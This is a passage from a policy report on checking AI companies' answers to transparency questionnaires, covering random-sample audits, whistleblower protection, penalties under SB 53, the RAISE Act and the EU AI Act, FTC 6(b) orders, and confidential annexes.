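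An auditor's skill and independence matter a lot. In New York City's hiring audits, for example, state auditors found many more potential problems than city staff had in the same documents.

Whistleblowers can report facts that no document contains, but the law may not protect the people who know them. SB 53 bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who report violations to the authorities or to managers, but only if those employees assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. Pellam's testers would not qualify because, according to the California State Assembly, a late amendment dropped contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports criticism that the changes left too few people protected. Other employees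 can still rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The easiest check is to compare a company's statements with each other. Silva and colleagues cite a study of more than 100,000 apps available on both iPhone and Android, which found that 60% declared different practices on the two platforms. A contradiction shows that something is wrong, but not which statement is false. Statements that match can also both be false. Of the 3,281 iPhone apps that left out data they collected, 2,346 had labels that matched their privacy policies, so comparing the two documents would not have revealed the omissions.

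### How many answers should an organiser check?

A small random sample can catch a company that gives several false answers. Suppose 4 of a company's 39 answers are false and a checker picks 10 at random. The checker misses all four only if they are among the 29 unchecked answers, and the chance of that is:

(29 × 28 × 27 × 26) ÷ (39 × 38 × 37 × 36) = 0.29

The chance of finding at least one false answer is therefore about 71%. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers.

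| False answers among 39 | 5 checked | 10 checked | 20 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 26% | 51% |
| 2 | 24% | 45% | 77% |
| 4 | 44% | 71% | 95% |
| 8 | 70% | 93% | 99.9% |

These figures assume that a check always exposes a false answer. If it does so only 60% of the time, roughly the rate of the iPhone program, the 71% falls to about 50%. But a company that gives four false answers every year would have only about a 2% chance of passing three annual audits if checks always worked.

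A clean result is weak evidence about any single answer. A company with one false answer has about a 74% chance of passing a ten-answer audit, so the organiser should publish which answers it checked and avoid labelling the whole report "verified".

The organiser should draw the answers to check after the deadline for reports, because the company must not know in advance which ones they will be. The organiser then marks each drawn answer as confirmed, contradicted or uncheckable. Without the "uncheckable" mark, a company that wrote only sentences like Answer A would never fail.

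Ten checks on each of the 31 Hiroshima reports filed between June and September 2026 would take one person about eight months if each check took half a day, which is a guess. The organiser could save time by checking fewer answers from companies that have passed before, as long as every company still had some chance of an audit.

### What a false answer costs

Penalties for false statements about AI range from removal from a web page to a share of a company's worldwide turnover.

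| Rule | Highest penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima framework | Removal from the list of participants | No known removal |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | AI Office can enforce it since 2 August 2026 |
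| US securities law | Varies by case | In force, with SEC cases about AI since 2024 |

California's SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), bars them from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Only these larger developers can be fined, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

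California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk seems to cover a developer's answers on the voluntary Hiroshima form, because it isn't limited to documents that SB 53 requires. A false statement there could cost a large company up to $1 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Most of the form's subjects, such as copyright, would usually fall outside the ban.

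Before passing the bill, California legislators made late changes that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and exempted statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, according to the State Assembly. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment also reduced the maximum penalties, from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amended law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

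A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year. The EU's maximum for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million, or 3%. The EU's AI Office can also fine a company that ignores its requests for information or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply. The word "incomplete" matters because a vague reply is rarely incorrect but often leaves out what the question asked for.

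In the US, the SEC has used general securities law against "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates its use of AI. The investment adviser Delphia paid $225,000 in March 2024 to settle charges that it had falsely claimed to use AI that drew on clients' data. In January 2025 the SEC brought a case against Presto Automation, which had said its voice system removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders, although people helped with most of them. Presto paid no fine. Both companies had made claims that investigators could compare with the product, whereas a promise to use AI responsibly would probably have counted as puffery.

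Fines also depend on someone finding the false statement. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as an arrangement in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify it. Government verification is less developed, and the paper urges California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it uses outside assessors, but not to hire any.

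### A form that companies have to answer

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, order a company to answer questions in writing, even if it doesn't suspect the company of breaking the law. The FTC can require the answers to be under oath. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies with chatbots that can act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Among other things, it asked how they test and monitor for harm before and after release, particularly harm to children, and how they enforce age limits.

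The subjects are about as broad as those on the Hiroshima form. The difference lies in the instructions, and the standard wording of 6(b) orders would improve almost any questionnaire. The company must repeat each question above its answer, so it can't merge two questions and skip the harder one. If it can't answer fully, it must give what it has and explain what is missing and why. An official who prepared the report, or supervised its preparation from the company's records, must swear to it. An AI questionnaire could adapt the wording like this:

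> A questionnaire could include this invented instruction: "Answer each part of each question from your records, and list the records you used. If you cannot answer a part, give the information you have, state what is missing and explain why. The person who signs this form must have prepared the answers or supervised their preparation."

Under the second sentence, respondents may give an incomplete answer, but they breach the instructions if they leave a gap without saying so. The last sentence prevents an executive who has never seen the test results from signing on behalf of those who have.

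The FTC's powers are weaker than they look. A company that doesn't file faces a daily penalty that would be trivial for Meta, although the FTC can also ask a court to compel an answer. Knowingly filing a false report is a crime. The public may wait a long time, since the FTC usually publishes an overall report instead of each company's answers. Its report on the orders it sent to social media and video companies in December 2020 appeared in September 2024. After a delay that long, an account of how a company tests chatbots would be of little use to a parent or a customer.

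### Public answers and confidential annexes

Publishing some evidence would help attackers or competitors, so a questionnaire may need a confidential annex that only a regulator or another trusted body can read. Without one, a company has a legitimate reason to leave that evidence out. The OECD publishes organisations' Hiroshima reports in full and tells them not to include confidential information, although it can ask for private supporting material separately.

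California uses both methods. A developer may black out parts of a published safety document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these through a records request.

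Fewer people can check an answer in an annex. If Brackwater publishes the dates of Pellam's tests, Pellam's staff, a former Brackwater engineer or a rival testing firm might notice a mistake. But if the dates are in an annex, the public depends on a few officials who may lack the time or expertise to check them. The SEC's private comment letters had no clear effect on how investors responded to companies' earnings, even though SEC officials had read the filings closely.

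It is sensible to publish the claim and put only the sensitive proof, such as Pellam's 1,200 requests, in the annex. The regulator could then state publicly, for each annex, whether anyone had read it and whether it supported the public answer. A good reason to require this is that the regulator would be embarrassed to report that it had received an annex and not read it.

### Do penalties make answers vaguer?

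Penalizing only false answers may lead companies to give vague ones, as the threat of shareholder lawsuits may make their risk warnings vaguer. SB 53 is too new to show whether fines for false statements about AI have this effect.

Respondents to tick-box forms can also protect themselves by admitting to everything. *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024) examined 70 Android labels and classed 11% as over-reporting, because they declared every type of data, as Instagram's did, or nearly every purpose for most types. *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (2023) found that over-reporting persisted ten months after Google's deadline for the form. Over-reporting is unlikely to get a developer into trouble for hiding something, but users can't learn from such a label what the app really does. An AI company could do the same on a questionnaire by listing every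 conceivable risk.

The same 2024 paper classed 13% of the labels as under-reporting because they declared no data or only one type. One of these labels was for Signal, a messaging app designed to collect very little data. A short answer may be true, so an organiser shouldn't treat it as evasion without checking.

One remedy is to penalise missing facts as well as false ones. Suppose a regulator audits 10 of 39 answers and fines a company $100,000 for a false one. Brackwater thinks there is a 5% chance that a precise answer about its testing contains a mistake. The expected cost of being precise is:

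(10 ÷ 39) × 0.05 × $100,000 = about $1,280

A vague answer costs nothing, so Brackwater's lawyers will prefer it. But the regulator can spot a missing failure count by reading the form, without an audit. If it always charged $2,000 for each missing fact, the precise answer would be cheaper. A company with something serious to hide might still pay $2,000 to keep a bad result private, so its charge would have to rise until it answered.

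The regulator should tie any fine to particular facts that the question asks for, such as the number of failures, because a fine for "vagueness" would lead to arguments about style. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail required in companies' safety frameworks among the choices California still has to make. A company with a good reason to withhold a fact could put it in the annex.

Protecting honest mistakes also makes it safer for companies to give precise answers. Under SB 53's exemption for good faith, Brackwater could publish a count of 31 failures, discover two more in the logs and correct the figure without fear of a fine, provided that its original count was reasonable. A careless company may try to hide behind the exemption. An organiser could go further than SB 53 and impose no penalty for errors that a company reports before an auditor finds them.

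A voluntary scheme can't fine anyone, and a stricter one may lose participants. The OECD could still print "failure count not given" beside an answer, and customers could write a supplier's answers into the contract, so that a false answer would breach it. The questionnaire's own rules should not penalize a company for honestly answering "we ran no tests", even if a customer then buys from another supplier.
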